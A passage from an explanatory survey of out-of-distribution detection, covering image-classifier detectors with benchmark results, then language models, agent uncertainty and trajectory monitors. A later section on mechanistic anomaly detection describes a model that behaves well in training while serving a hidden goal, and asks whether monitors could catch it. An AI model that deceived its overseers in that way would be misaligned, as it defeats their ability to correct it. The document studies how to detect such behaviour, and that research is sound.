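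The detector needs more memory and time. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision, and the detector must search them for each new image. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored features can expose the training data to privacy attacks, which matters if those data are patients' scans. The detector also has the cat-and-dog problem, and it may flag a rare but familiar case because few training images lie near it.

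Other detectors edit the features and then compute the energy score. ReAct caps unusually large features, because an unfamiliar image often produces a few that inflate the logits. ASH removes most of the small features and adjusts the rest. Both methods need access to the network's internals but no new training. They are sensitive to the network's design, because an edit that removes noise from one network's features may remove useful information from another's.

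### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. Training pushes the classifiers towards the same answers on familiar images but leaves them freer to differ on others, so disagreement is a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

Let H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c be the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is high when they are spread out. If M networks give probabilities p₁, …, p_M with average p̄, a common measure of their disagreement is

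S(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

Suppose two networks must choose between two classes. If both assign 50% to each class, the average prediction is also 50:50, with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own entropy is also 0.693, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. The image may just be ambiguous. If one network assigns 99% to the first class and the other assigns 99% to the second, the average is still 50:50, but each network's entropy is only 0.056, so the disagreement is 0.637. The softmax confidence of the averaged prediction is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

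Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. The networks can also all give the same wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues found that standard networks trained on the same pictures failed on many of the same sketches. If every network has learned the same shortcut, they won't disagree about an unfamiliar image that triggers it.

### Training with example outliers

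Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, teaches the classifier to be unsure about images outside its classes. During training, the developer shows it familiar images with their labels and also a collection of outliers, and minimises

average over familiar images of [−log p_y] + α × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c].

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, K is the number of classes, and α sets how much the outliers count. The first part is the ordinary training penalty. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K. After training, the developer can use the ordinary softmax score.

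The difficulty is that unfamiliar inputs in use may not resemble the outliers chosen for training. Zhang and colleagues used training outliers that shared no classes with the test images. But in the task where the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the outliers still looked much like one of the near-OOD collections. In that task, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.883 on near OOD, the highest of any method, compared with 0.803 for softmax confidence without the extra training. On far OOD, it scored 0.814, while a method trained without outliers reached 0.857.

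*RankOOD* (2025) proposes a detector based on the order in which a classifier ranks its classes, and reports a similar pattern. Only outlier exposure beat the detector on near OOD. On far OOD, the detector beat every method that trained with outliers when the familiar data was CIFAR-100 or the larger Tiny ImageNet.

A hospital that expects to receive brain scans with stroke damage could reasonably use such scans as outliers. That should help with stroke damage and perhaps similar abnormalities, but it is less likely to help with a fault that nobody anticipated.

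Retraining may also make the classifier less accurate on familiar images. In the OpenOOD tests, outlier exposure lowered this accuracy by about half a percentage point. UDG, another method that uses outliers, lowered it from 86.4% to 68.1% on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

### Comparing images with words

A vision-language model can act as a detector without training on the familiar images. CLIP, for example, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text, and its training made matching images and captions point in similar directions. The developer writes a phrase for each familiar class, such as "a photo of an electric ray", and computes its similarity s(x, t_c) to the image. A detector called MCM applies softmax to the similarities,

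p_c = exp(s(x, t_c)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, tⱼ)/τ),

where τ is a small constant that exaggerates differences. The top probability then serves as a familiarity score.

Like any softmax, this one must choose from a closed list. A detector called NegLabel adds words for things outside the list. Let A be the sum of exp(s/τ) over the familiar phrases and B the same sum over the added ones. The unfamiliarity score is

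S(x) = B / (A + B).

In an example with invented figures, a picture of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.25 to the next-best familiar phrase. With τ = 0.01, the usual value, the difference of 0.05 becomes a ratio of exp(5), or about 148 to 1, and MCM gives "electric ray" a probability of 99%. If "Denison barb" is then added to the outside words, with a similarity of 0.32, the difference of 0.02 between it and "electric ray" becomes a ratio of about 7.4 to 1, and the unfamiliarity score is 0.88.

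The developer therefore has to guess what might appear. NegLabel takes its outside words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and picks those least like the familiar class names. Another method, EOE, uses a language model to generate outlier categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to list 20 closely related categories for each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names.

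They tried these vocabularies with eight vision-language models. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detectors missed on average 74.6% of the 655 mislabelled photographs with the WordNet words, 70.2% with EOE's categories and 58.6% with the close relatives. When the researchers supplied the true names of the photographed objects, the average fell to 13.8%. The models could mostly see the difference once they had the right word. (The language model that wrote the list of relatives, GPT-5.4, had also supplied evidence to the people who named the photographs, which may have helped that list somewhat.)

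The ranking reversed for plants, which are far from most ImageNet classes. The WordNet words missed 1.2% of these unfamiliar images, while the close relatives missed 40.4%. Combining the two lists gave the best average over 13 other collections, by a small margin.

*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model pictures before it proposes outlier names. For near OOD, the pictures are a representative image from each familiar class. The researchers found that these images made the proposed names too similar to the familiar classes to help with far OOD, so for that task they used artificial pictures of other things. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.9956 on far OOD across sets of birds, cars, food and pets. Taking the largest similarity from CLIP gave 0.9954, so the additional models improved far OOD detection very little.

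A developer with training images can also adapt the vision-language model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a language model write descriptions that separate similar classes, such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur". They train the system to match images with these descriptions and then use an energy score. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, they report AUROC gains of 0.01 to 0.04 over the best earlier method on four test collections.

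Some of the changes that concern a hospital are probably hard to describe in words. For example, no common noun distinguishes a mammogram taken on a new scanner from one taken on the old scanner. Specialist images may also be rare in the model's training data, in which case even the familiar phrases could match them badly.

### Does any method win throughout?

OpenOOD is the closest thing the field has to a standard test. Edition 1.5 came out in June 2023 (OpenOOD, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2023), and researchers still use its division into near and far OOD (e.g. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, 2026). The table gives AUROCs from edition 1.5 for three of its tasks. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in 10 classes, ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and ImageNet-1K has all 1,000 classes.

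| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
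| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.890 | not tested | not tested |

No method is best in every case, and Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their full set of methods. ASH ranks last on CIFAR-10 but first on ImageNet-1K. Nearest neighbours beats softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 but falls behind it on near OOD as the number of classes grows. Outlier exposure ranks first on near OOD in the two tasks where it was tested, but does worse than softmax confidence on far OOD in ImageNet-200. The paper's main comparison did not include an ensemble of separately trained classifiers.

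Every method in the table does better on far OOD than on near OOD. This is partly by construction for ImageNet, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections of unfamiliar images by how well detectors did on them. The size of the gap still matters, because ASH's AUROC of 0.957 on far OOD is a poor guide to how well it detects inputs that resemble the training data, where it scored 0.782.

The ranking also depends on the classifier. The ImageNet-1K figures come from ResNet-50, and Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct did much worse on transformers, a newer network design. Rozumnyi and colleagues saw a similar reversal on EVA02-L, a large transformer, where a version of ASH missed 87.2% of their mislabelled photographs and the energy score missed 67.2%. Mahalanobis methods do very poorly in the table, but versions with the newer adjustments came first on six of the eight classifiers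 Rozumnyi and colleagues tested.

Changing the classifier may help more than changing the detector. Softmax confidence on EVA02-L missed 70.5% of the mislabelled photographs, while the best of 21 detectors on ResNet-50 missed 80.2%. The improvement was larger on the collections that OpenOOD uses. On NINCO, a near-OOD collection, the best detector for ResNet-50 missed 59.4% of the images and the best for EVA02-L missed 16.9%. On OpenImage-O, a far-OOD collection, the figures were 44.9% and 5.8%.

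These results slightly overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best one for each collection after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose in advance. Some of the images may also have been more familiar to the newer model. OpenOOD's other near-OOD collection, SSB-hard, takes its classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, and EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21K before it was fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes.

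Vision-language detectors also have mixed results. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes one with more carefully chosen outside phrases. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.842 on NINCO, and 0.967 and 0.937 on two far-OOD collections. Of the detectors Rozumnyi and colleagues tried, the best vision-language one missed 51.2% of their mislabelled photographs, fewer than any built on an ordinary classifier. On NINCO, however, the vision-language models missed about 41% on average with their best vocabulary, compared with 16.9% for EVA02-L with its best detector.

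In all these tests, only new classes count as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that included blurred, restyled and otherwise altered pictures of the familiar classes, which detectors were supposed to accept as familiar. The near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet-1K fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most methods lost more than 0.10, because they tended to flag the altered pictures too. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that such flags may be welcome in medicine.

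### Choosing a detector

When only the model's outputs are available, the choice of score depends on which outputs the supplier provides. With logits, a developer can compute both softmax confidence and energy with almost no extra computation. Energy is the better first choice if the likely inputs are plainly different from the training data, and softmax confidence is at least as good if they differ only slightly. If the supplier returns only probabilities, the developer can't compute energy, because softmax removes the overall level of the logits. If the supplier returns only a label, the developer needs a separate model that examines the input. A vision-language model can do this for everyday photographs, but it measures distance from the list of class names rather than from what the classifier learned.

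Access to the classifier's features adds more options. For a recent, large classifier, the relative Mahalanobis distance with scaled features is a sensible first choice, and it needs little storage. Nearest neighbours is worth trying when there are few classes and the organisation may lawfully keep features derived from its training data. ReAct adds little running time and suits older networks such as ResNet-50. The organisation should also test softmax confidence on its own cases, because a method that can't beat it there isn't worth maintaining. This comparison matters more when the inputs aren't ordinary photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling* notes that most detectors were developed and tuned on natural images, and it searched for new settings for each benchmark.

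If the developer can retrain the classifier, switching to a stronger pretrained one is probably the best use of effort, followed by training on more varied images. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each picture, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822 and also improved the classifier's accuracy. Outlier exposure makes sense when the developer can collect examples close to the unfamiliar cases that worry the organisation most. An ensemble needs no such examples, but it requires running several networks on every case.

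## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and behaviour in language models and agents

Detectors for image classifiers rely on a short list of classes and a set of training images that the developer can measure. A developer who builds on a language model usually has neither. Agents are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Unfamiliar behaviour is even harder to detect in agents, because a series of ordinary steps can be unusual as a whole.

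### What counts as unfamiliar

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and then tune it on a smaller set of instructions, answers and ratings. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) points out that these collections are often proprietary, and that even an open one is too large for computing the averages that many detectors need. A small sample may not help much, because the text is so varied that the sample could easily be biased.

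Looking for exact matches wouldn't help either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so almost every prompt of that length is a new string, even when it is a routine request to move a clinic appointment.

What is familiar can also differ between the two stages of training. For example, advice on picking locks is common on the internet but may be rare among the tuning examples. The task or the tools may also be new even when the words are familiar. A model may have read thousands of appointment letters but never had a tool that cancels appointments.

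In practice, researchers choose a reference collection, such as the articles on which they tuned a summarising model, and score new inputs by how much they differ from it. This is probably the more useful comparison for many organisations. A clinic, for example, wants to know whether a message resembles the ones on which it tested its assistant, and it can collect those test messages. But a high score means only that the message is unlike the reference collection, and the model may have seen plenty of similar text elsewhere.

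### Token likelihood

The simplest score uses the probabilities that the model already computes. If a text has T tokens, and the model gives token t the probability p_t after reading everything before it, the text's perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11. If one token in three has a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises to about 5. The improbable tokens might belong to a new kind of request or to an unusual surname in a routine message. Perplexity can't distinguish these cases because it depends on wording as well as meaning. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer to a question, but the model may assign them very different probabilities.

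A developer can compute perplexity for the user's prompt, where a high value indicates unusual wording, or for the model's reply, where it indicates that the model assigned low probability to the words it produced. High perplexity in the reply is more suggestive of an error.

Neither is a dependable sign of unfamiliar content. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) gave texts from four other sources to a summarising model tuned on BBC articles. The perplexity of its summaries detected unfamiliar texts with an AUROC of 0.826 for Reddit posts and 0.779 for chat conversations, but 0.417 for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. A score below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar articles than on the familiar ones. One possible reason is that a model can fall back on a stock phrase when it struggles with a text. Jie Ren and colleagues had earlier reported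 that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Once the model has started that sentence, the rest may well have high probability.

### Distances between internal representations

A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. In 2023 Ren and colleagues averaged these vectors into one per text. They then measured that vector's Mahalanobis distance from the average of the reference texts, much as detectors do with image features.

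The weakness is that averaging can hide differences between texts. Suppose each familiar text has two tokens, one at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has them at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so the distance between their averages cannot distinguish them.

AP-OOD, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. For a learned direction w and token vectors z₁, …, z_S, the weight of token s and the pooled value are

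a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σᵣ exp(β w·zᵣ) and m(w) = Σ a_s (w·z_s).

The detector computes the same pooled value over all the reference texts together, m̃(w), and adds up the squared differences over several directions:

S(x) = Σⱼ (m(wⱼ) − m̃(wⱼ))².

In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have projections of 2 and −2. The first gets 98% of the weight, so the pooled value is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a projection of 0. The familiar text therefore scores about 0 and the unfamiliar one about 3.7. When β = 0, all the weights are equal, and with enough directions the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance between averages. Training selects directions along which the familiar texts stay close together, and a penalty prevents it from shrinking every direction to zero.

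At a 5% false alarm rate, the averaged Mahalanobis detector missed 92.2% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, while AP-OOD missed 12.9%. Across all four unfamiliar sources, the average miss rates were 39.7% for Mahalanobis, 60.6% for nearest neighbours, 27.8% for the best earlier method and 4.7% for AP-OOD. On English-to-French translation, however, AP-OOD only reduced the miss rate from 77.1% to 70.4%, so a team that translates documents shouldn't expect miss rates as low as those for summarisation.

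All of these distances detect unfamiliarity. A *Daily Mail* article can be far from the BBC collection and still get a perfectly good summary.

### Modelling typical safe text

A company that runs a chatbot may care more about harmful prompts than strange ones. Most filters learn from examples of harm, so they are weak against kinds missing from those examples. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, T3, that instead models safe prompts and treats any large departure from them as a possible threat. T3 learns from about 40,000 ordinary instructions and questions and uses no harmful examples.

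T3 uses three separate models to turn each prompt into a vector, and takes four measurements with each model. It draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour, and records whether the new prompt lies in any of these balls and in how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test, and records whether this ball contains any safe prompts and what share of them. A statistical model fitted to the 12 measurements for safe prompts then scores the new prompt. The two measurements from the ball around the new prompt depend on which other prompts arrive in the same batch, so an operator would need to test T3 on realistic batches.

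The researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of the harmful texts and report the share of safe prompts flagged, which is a false alarm rate, unlike the miss rates given so far. On six collections of toxic or hateful comments, the better version of T3 flagged between 2.0% and 18.6% of safe prompts. On OffensEval, Ganguly and colleagues compare T3's 2.0% with 75.2% for what they call the best baseline, but their own results include a stronger baseline, the commercial filter Perspective, at 51.7%. On Civil Comments, Perspective did better than T3, flagging 14.1% of safe prompts compared with 17.2%.

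A larger concern is that the harmful texts came from the benchmarks, while the safe ones came from the researchers' own collection of instructions. A hateful tweet differs from a recipe request in many ways besides being hateful, so a detector that merely recognised tweets would do well on this test. The claim that T3 works in more than 14 languages has the same problem. If the safe prompts were in English, as the description suggests, a detector that flagged everything in French would also score well. A fair test would include harmless tweets and harmless prompts in the other languages.

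T3 did worse than some safety filters on two other benchmarks. On the harmful questions in XSTest, which are short and plainly worded, the two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.58, while DuoGuard, a filter trained on harmful examples, reached 0.84. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that tend to set off safety filters, one version of T3 raised false alarms on 22.2% of prompts, compared with 14.8% for Meta's Llama Guard. T3 did much better than the filters on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with 15.8% false alarms compared with 66.5% for the next best.

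T3 therefore treats unfamiliarity as a sign of harm. It may catch a strange new attack that a trained filter would miss, but it is likely to let through a dangerous request in everyday language and to flag the first harmless request of a new kind. Checking the model's output every 20 tokens slowed generation by only 1.5% to 6%.

### Sampling several answers

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning so that rewordings don't count as disagreements. Usually a second model does the grouping by judging whether two answers imply each other. The score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across the groups.

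Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about a capital city. If all ten mean Paris, the entropy of their meanings is 0. If six mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille, it is 0.90.

The score detects likely errors, but only when the model's answers vary. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will repeat it ten times and score 0. An unfamiliar question can also produce consistent answers, right or wrong, and a vague question can produce several different correct ones. Unlike disagreement among separately trained classifiers, the score measures variation within a single model.

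Semantic entropy works less well when the answer comes at the end of a long chain of reasoning. Two valid solutions to an arithmetic problem may take different routes, so it is hard to judge whether they mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues found that semantic entropy with three samples did worse than the perplexity of a single answer in all six of their comparisons. Three samples is a small number, but each additional sample requires generating another full solution.

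### Hallucination detection as OOD detection

Liu and colleagues treat choosing the next token as classification with a very large number of classes. They compare a hallucination, which in their tests means any incorrect answer, to the error an image classifier makes when it is shown a dog but can only answer "cat" or "airplane". They adapt two detectors from image recognition that need only one answer from the language model and no extra training.

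The first, NCI, measures how closely the model's final feature vector z points towards the weight vector of the token it favours, after subtracting the average training feature μ. Only the developer can compute μ, so the paper instead uses the point at which the scores of all tokens are as equal as possible, which can be calculated from the model's weights alone. For the small Llama model tested, this point is zero. It worked better than an average taken from the benchmark's own training questions, with an AUROC of 0.661 compared with 0.628.

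The second, fDBD, estimates how far z would have to move before the model favoured a different token. For the favoured token ĉ and an alternative c, the distance is

D(z, c) = |logit_ĉ − logit_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

If the logits differ by 2 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 0.5, the distance is 4. The detector divides this distance by the length of z − μ, averages over the most likely alternatives, and averages again over every token in the answer. Leaving out the least likely alternatives helps a little, because the boundary with an irrelevant token is always far away.

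The table gives AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones on 1,221 commonsense questions (CSQA), 1,319 school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and 254 algebra questions (AQuA). SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between sampled answers.

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
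| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The two adapted detectors add about 2% to the running time, and fDBD is best or tied for best in every column. But its gains over the next-best method are often small, and an AUROC of 0.78 still means that many wrong answers score as more reliable than right ones. The advantage can also shrink on questions whose answers are only a few words long.

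I think the paper's title could mislead readers looking for a novelty detector. The mathematics comes from OOD detection, but the experiments measure likely error, on questions that may have been quite familiar. A model can give two tokens similar probabilities because an ordinary problem is hard. An organisation deciding which answers to check may want exactly this measure of likely error, and using it fits the advice of Guérin and colleagues to judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

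### How uncertainty builds up in an agent

An agent's answer depends on a series of choices, such as which document to open, which tool to use and what to do with the result. Small risks compound over many steps, but multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the overall chance only if the steps fail independently.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show with a coin why this can go wrong. Suppose that a task has two steps and that both succeed if the coin lands heads. An agent that reports 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its steps succeed as often as it says. Multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the reports are just as accurate and the task never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and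 correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Multiplication gives the chance that every step succeeds only if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

Multiplying an agent's success rates at each step can underestimate its chance of making no errors, because errors tend to cluster. Researchers measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to do chores. The simulator includes a planner that knows how far the agent is from its goal, and a step counted as wrong if it increased that distance. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of no wrong step, while the actual figure was 62.2%. At 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%. Multiplying the confidence levels that an agent states can instead overestimate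 its chance of success, because overconfidence compounds. In a separate test with chains of four questions, overconfidence distorted the result about ten times as much as the link between errors did.

The researchers also asked agents, at every step, how likely the whole task was to succeed. Besides ALFWorld, they used HotpotQA, where the agent searches for articles to answer each of 300 questions in at most six steps. A positive gap in the table means the stated chance was higher than the actual success rate. The last two columns show how well the agent's stated chance and the number of steps taken so far each ranked successful runs above failed ones.

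| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps | AUROC, stated chance | AUROC, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 | better than step count | 0.495 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

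Every agent was too confident late in its runs, though Gemini's late-run figure comes from only 13 reports. In ALFWorld, this is partly because successful runs usually end early. A run still going at step 45 is probably failing, and the agents did not lower their forecasts nearly enough. This is also why the step count predicted outcomes better than the agents' forecasts did. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, since runs it gave a higher chance of success failed more often.

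Averaging over all the steps can hide the problem, because early underconfidence cancels late overconfidence. Correcting the forecasts against past results doesn't solve it. When Lin and colleagues did this for Llama, the corrected forecast became almost constant at 11%, which was right on average but didn't help identify the runs that were going wrong.

The timing of mistakes also makes it harder to intervene. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both agents reported about 85% confidence in that step. They got back to where they had been in about 60% of cases, but only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. The researchers conclude that undoing the damage used up the remaining steps.

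None of these measures of likely failure indicates whether the agent's situation is new. The long runs used small open models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran only the short task, so a current frontier agent might do better over 50 steps. The ranking of the signals changed between set-ups, which suggests that a team should compare stated confidence with a plain step count on its own tasks before relying on stated confidence.

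Sampling is also awkward for agents. Taking five samples at each of 50 steps requires 250 generations, and repeating a run may not be possible if the first attempt sent an email or deleted a file. Comparing actions by meaning is also unreliable, because actions that look similar can have different effects. Two commands that delete a folder can differ by one character in the folder's name, and only one of them may destroy important records.

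### Anomalies in a sequence of actions

Some researchers look for runs that don't resemble good ones, rather than relying on the agent's confidence. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first tests the obvious method of turning each step into a vector, averaging the vectors and looking for outliers. This method scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector both finds most anomalies and raises few false alarms. It did poorly because averaging hides one bad step among many good ones, the same reason Hofmann and colleagues gave for text.

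The next detector was a small model trained to match each task with the steps that properly carry it out, so that a run with a poor match would stand out. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the detector performed poorly on runs in a different format. It also ignored the order of the steps, so deleting a file before backing up the folder looked the same as correctly backing up first. The project therefore moved on to a model that reads the steps in sequence.

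The first detector flags unfamiliar runs, while the second flags runs that don't fit the task, which is a closer proxy for error. Neither checks for harm, and an agent that efficiently carries out a harmful instruction may fit its task very well.

*TrajAD* (2026) adds the task of finding where a run went wrong. A monitor periodically checks the whole record of the run, which contains the agent's thought, its action and what it observed afterwards at each step. If the monitor finds an error at step t, it stops the agent before step t + 1, returns it to step t − 1 and lets it try again. This would save the steps that ALFWorld agents wasted on repairs, if the monitor catches the error quickly. It only works for actions that the system can reverse, so it would not undo a sent message.

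### Flagging unusual internal reasons

A system can produce normal-looking outputs in an abnormal way. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch this by examining the model's internal workings. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. Paul Christiano described it in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which reports joint work with Mark Xu.

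His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Usually the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond will still be there. But it might also predict one because a thief will put a fake in its place or tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in each case, so nobody can tell from it whether the diamond will still be there. The proposal is to collect cases in which the diamond stayed in the vault, explain how the model's internal computation produces its prediction in those cases, and check whether the explanation still holds for each new case.

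A mechanistic anomaly occurs when a model processes an input in an unusual way, even if the input itself is ordinary. A strange input that the model processes normally does not count. Christiano worries most about a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to serve some hidden goal, and then acts on that goal once it is in use. He hopes that the change would show up as a different internal mechanism, so that the operators could shut the system down and retrain it. He concedes that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be a disaster, or if nobody can judge the flagged case properly.

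One objection is that such a model's reasons might not change, because it pursues the same goal in training and in use and only concludes that a different action now serves it. A useful model needs that kind of flexibility in new situations, but a detector that allows it may also miss the betrayal. Christiano replies that the model's answers vary for different reasons in the two settings. In training they change with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but in use they change with its strategy. A detector's ability to pick out that difference depends on how "explanation" is defined, and ARC had no adequate definition when he wrote.

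The opposite worry is that harmless anomalies could be common. In an interview about the research, Daniel Filan (2023) and Xu treated the link between anomalies and bad behaviour as one of its core problems. ARC has since given the idea a smaller role, and its later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists it as an optional part of the plan.

Researchers have also tried simpler statistics. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learned the typical pattern of the model's internal signals on Alice's easy questions. It then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions by how far their signals were from that pattern, measured as Mahalanobis distance.

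Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were only responding to the name, Alice or Bob. They replaced each of the two names with 16 others and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data. This made detection harder on most of the datasets, often much harder. They then tried many kinds of internal signal and scoring rule on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with questions on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

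The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral but 0.791 on Llama. For Llama, the averages on subjects other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Different methods tended to fail on the same datasets, so combining them may help less than hoped.

The best detector also worked when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer. For Llama, its AUROC was 0.806 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.766 where they disagreed. This is consistent with the method detecting an unusual way of reaching an answer rather than an error, although it might still be responding to traces of the names. The faulty rules were much simpler than a deceptive plan, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method would catch one.

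These averages come from what Johnston and colleagues call the offline setting, in which the detector may also learn from unlabelled test cases, including anomalies. This suits an operator who can accept some failures and improve the detector afterwards. Catching an anomaly the first time it occurs requires the online setting, in which the detector learns only from trusted examples. Scores were somewhat lower in that setting. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests.

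## Testing a detector and reading its scores

To test a detector, a developer runs it on a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones and compares the scores. The familiar set usually comes from data held back from training. For the unfamiliar set, the developer has to guess what might turn up in use and collect examples of it. The results give little evidence of how the detector will score kinds of input the developer didn't think of.

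### What the usual numbers hide

Suppose a detector gives 90% of unfamiliar scans a higher score than any familiar scan, but can't distinguish the other 10% from familiar scans at all. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which looks excellent. If the threshold flags 5% of familiar scans, the detector misses 9.5% of the unfamiliar ones. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar scans, it would have to flag half of the 10% it can't distinguish, and therefore half of all familiar scans.

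The false alarm rate at 95% detection, here 50%, is a common test result because it reveals a difficult minority of cases that the average performance measured by AUROC can hide. Papers often call it FPR95, but some use that name for a different measure. Li and colleagues use it for the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, which would be 9.5% for this detector.

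None of these figures shows whether the missed scans have anything in common. They could be a random tenth of the unfamiliar set, or they could include every scan of a patient with stroke damage. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, softmax confidence on the network ResNet-50 missed 66.2% of the images in Textures, a collection of pictures of surfaces, at a 5% false alarm rate. But on the striped surfaces in the collection, every score based on the classifier's outputs did about as well as guessing.

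The figures also stay the same whether unfamiliar inputs make up one in 10 cases or one in 10,000, so a clinic can't use them to work out how many of its flags will be correct.

### Atypical features and uncertain labels

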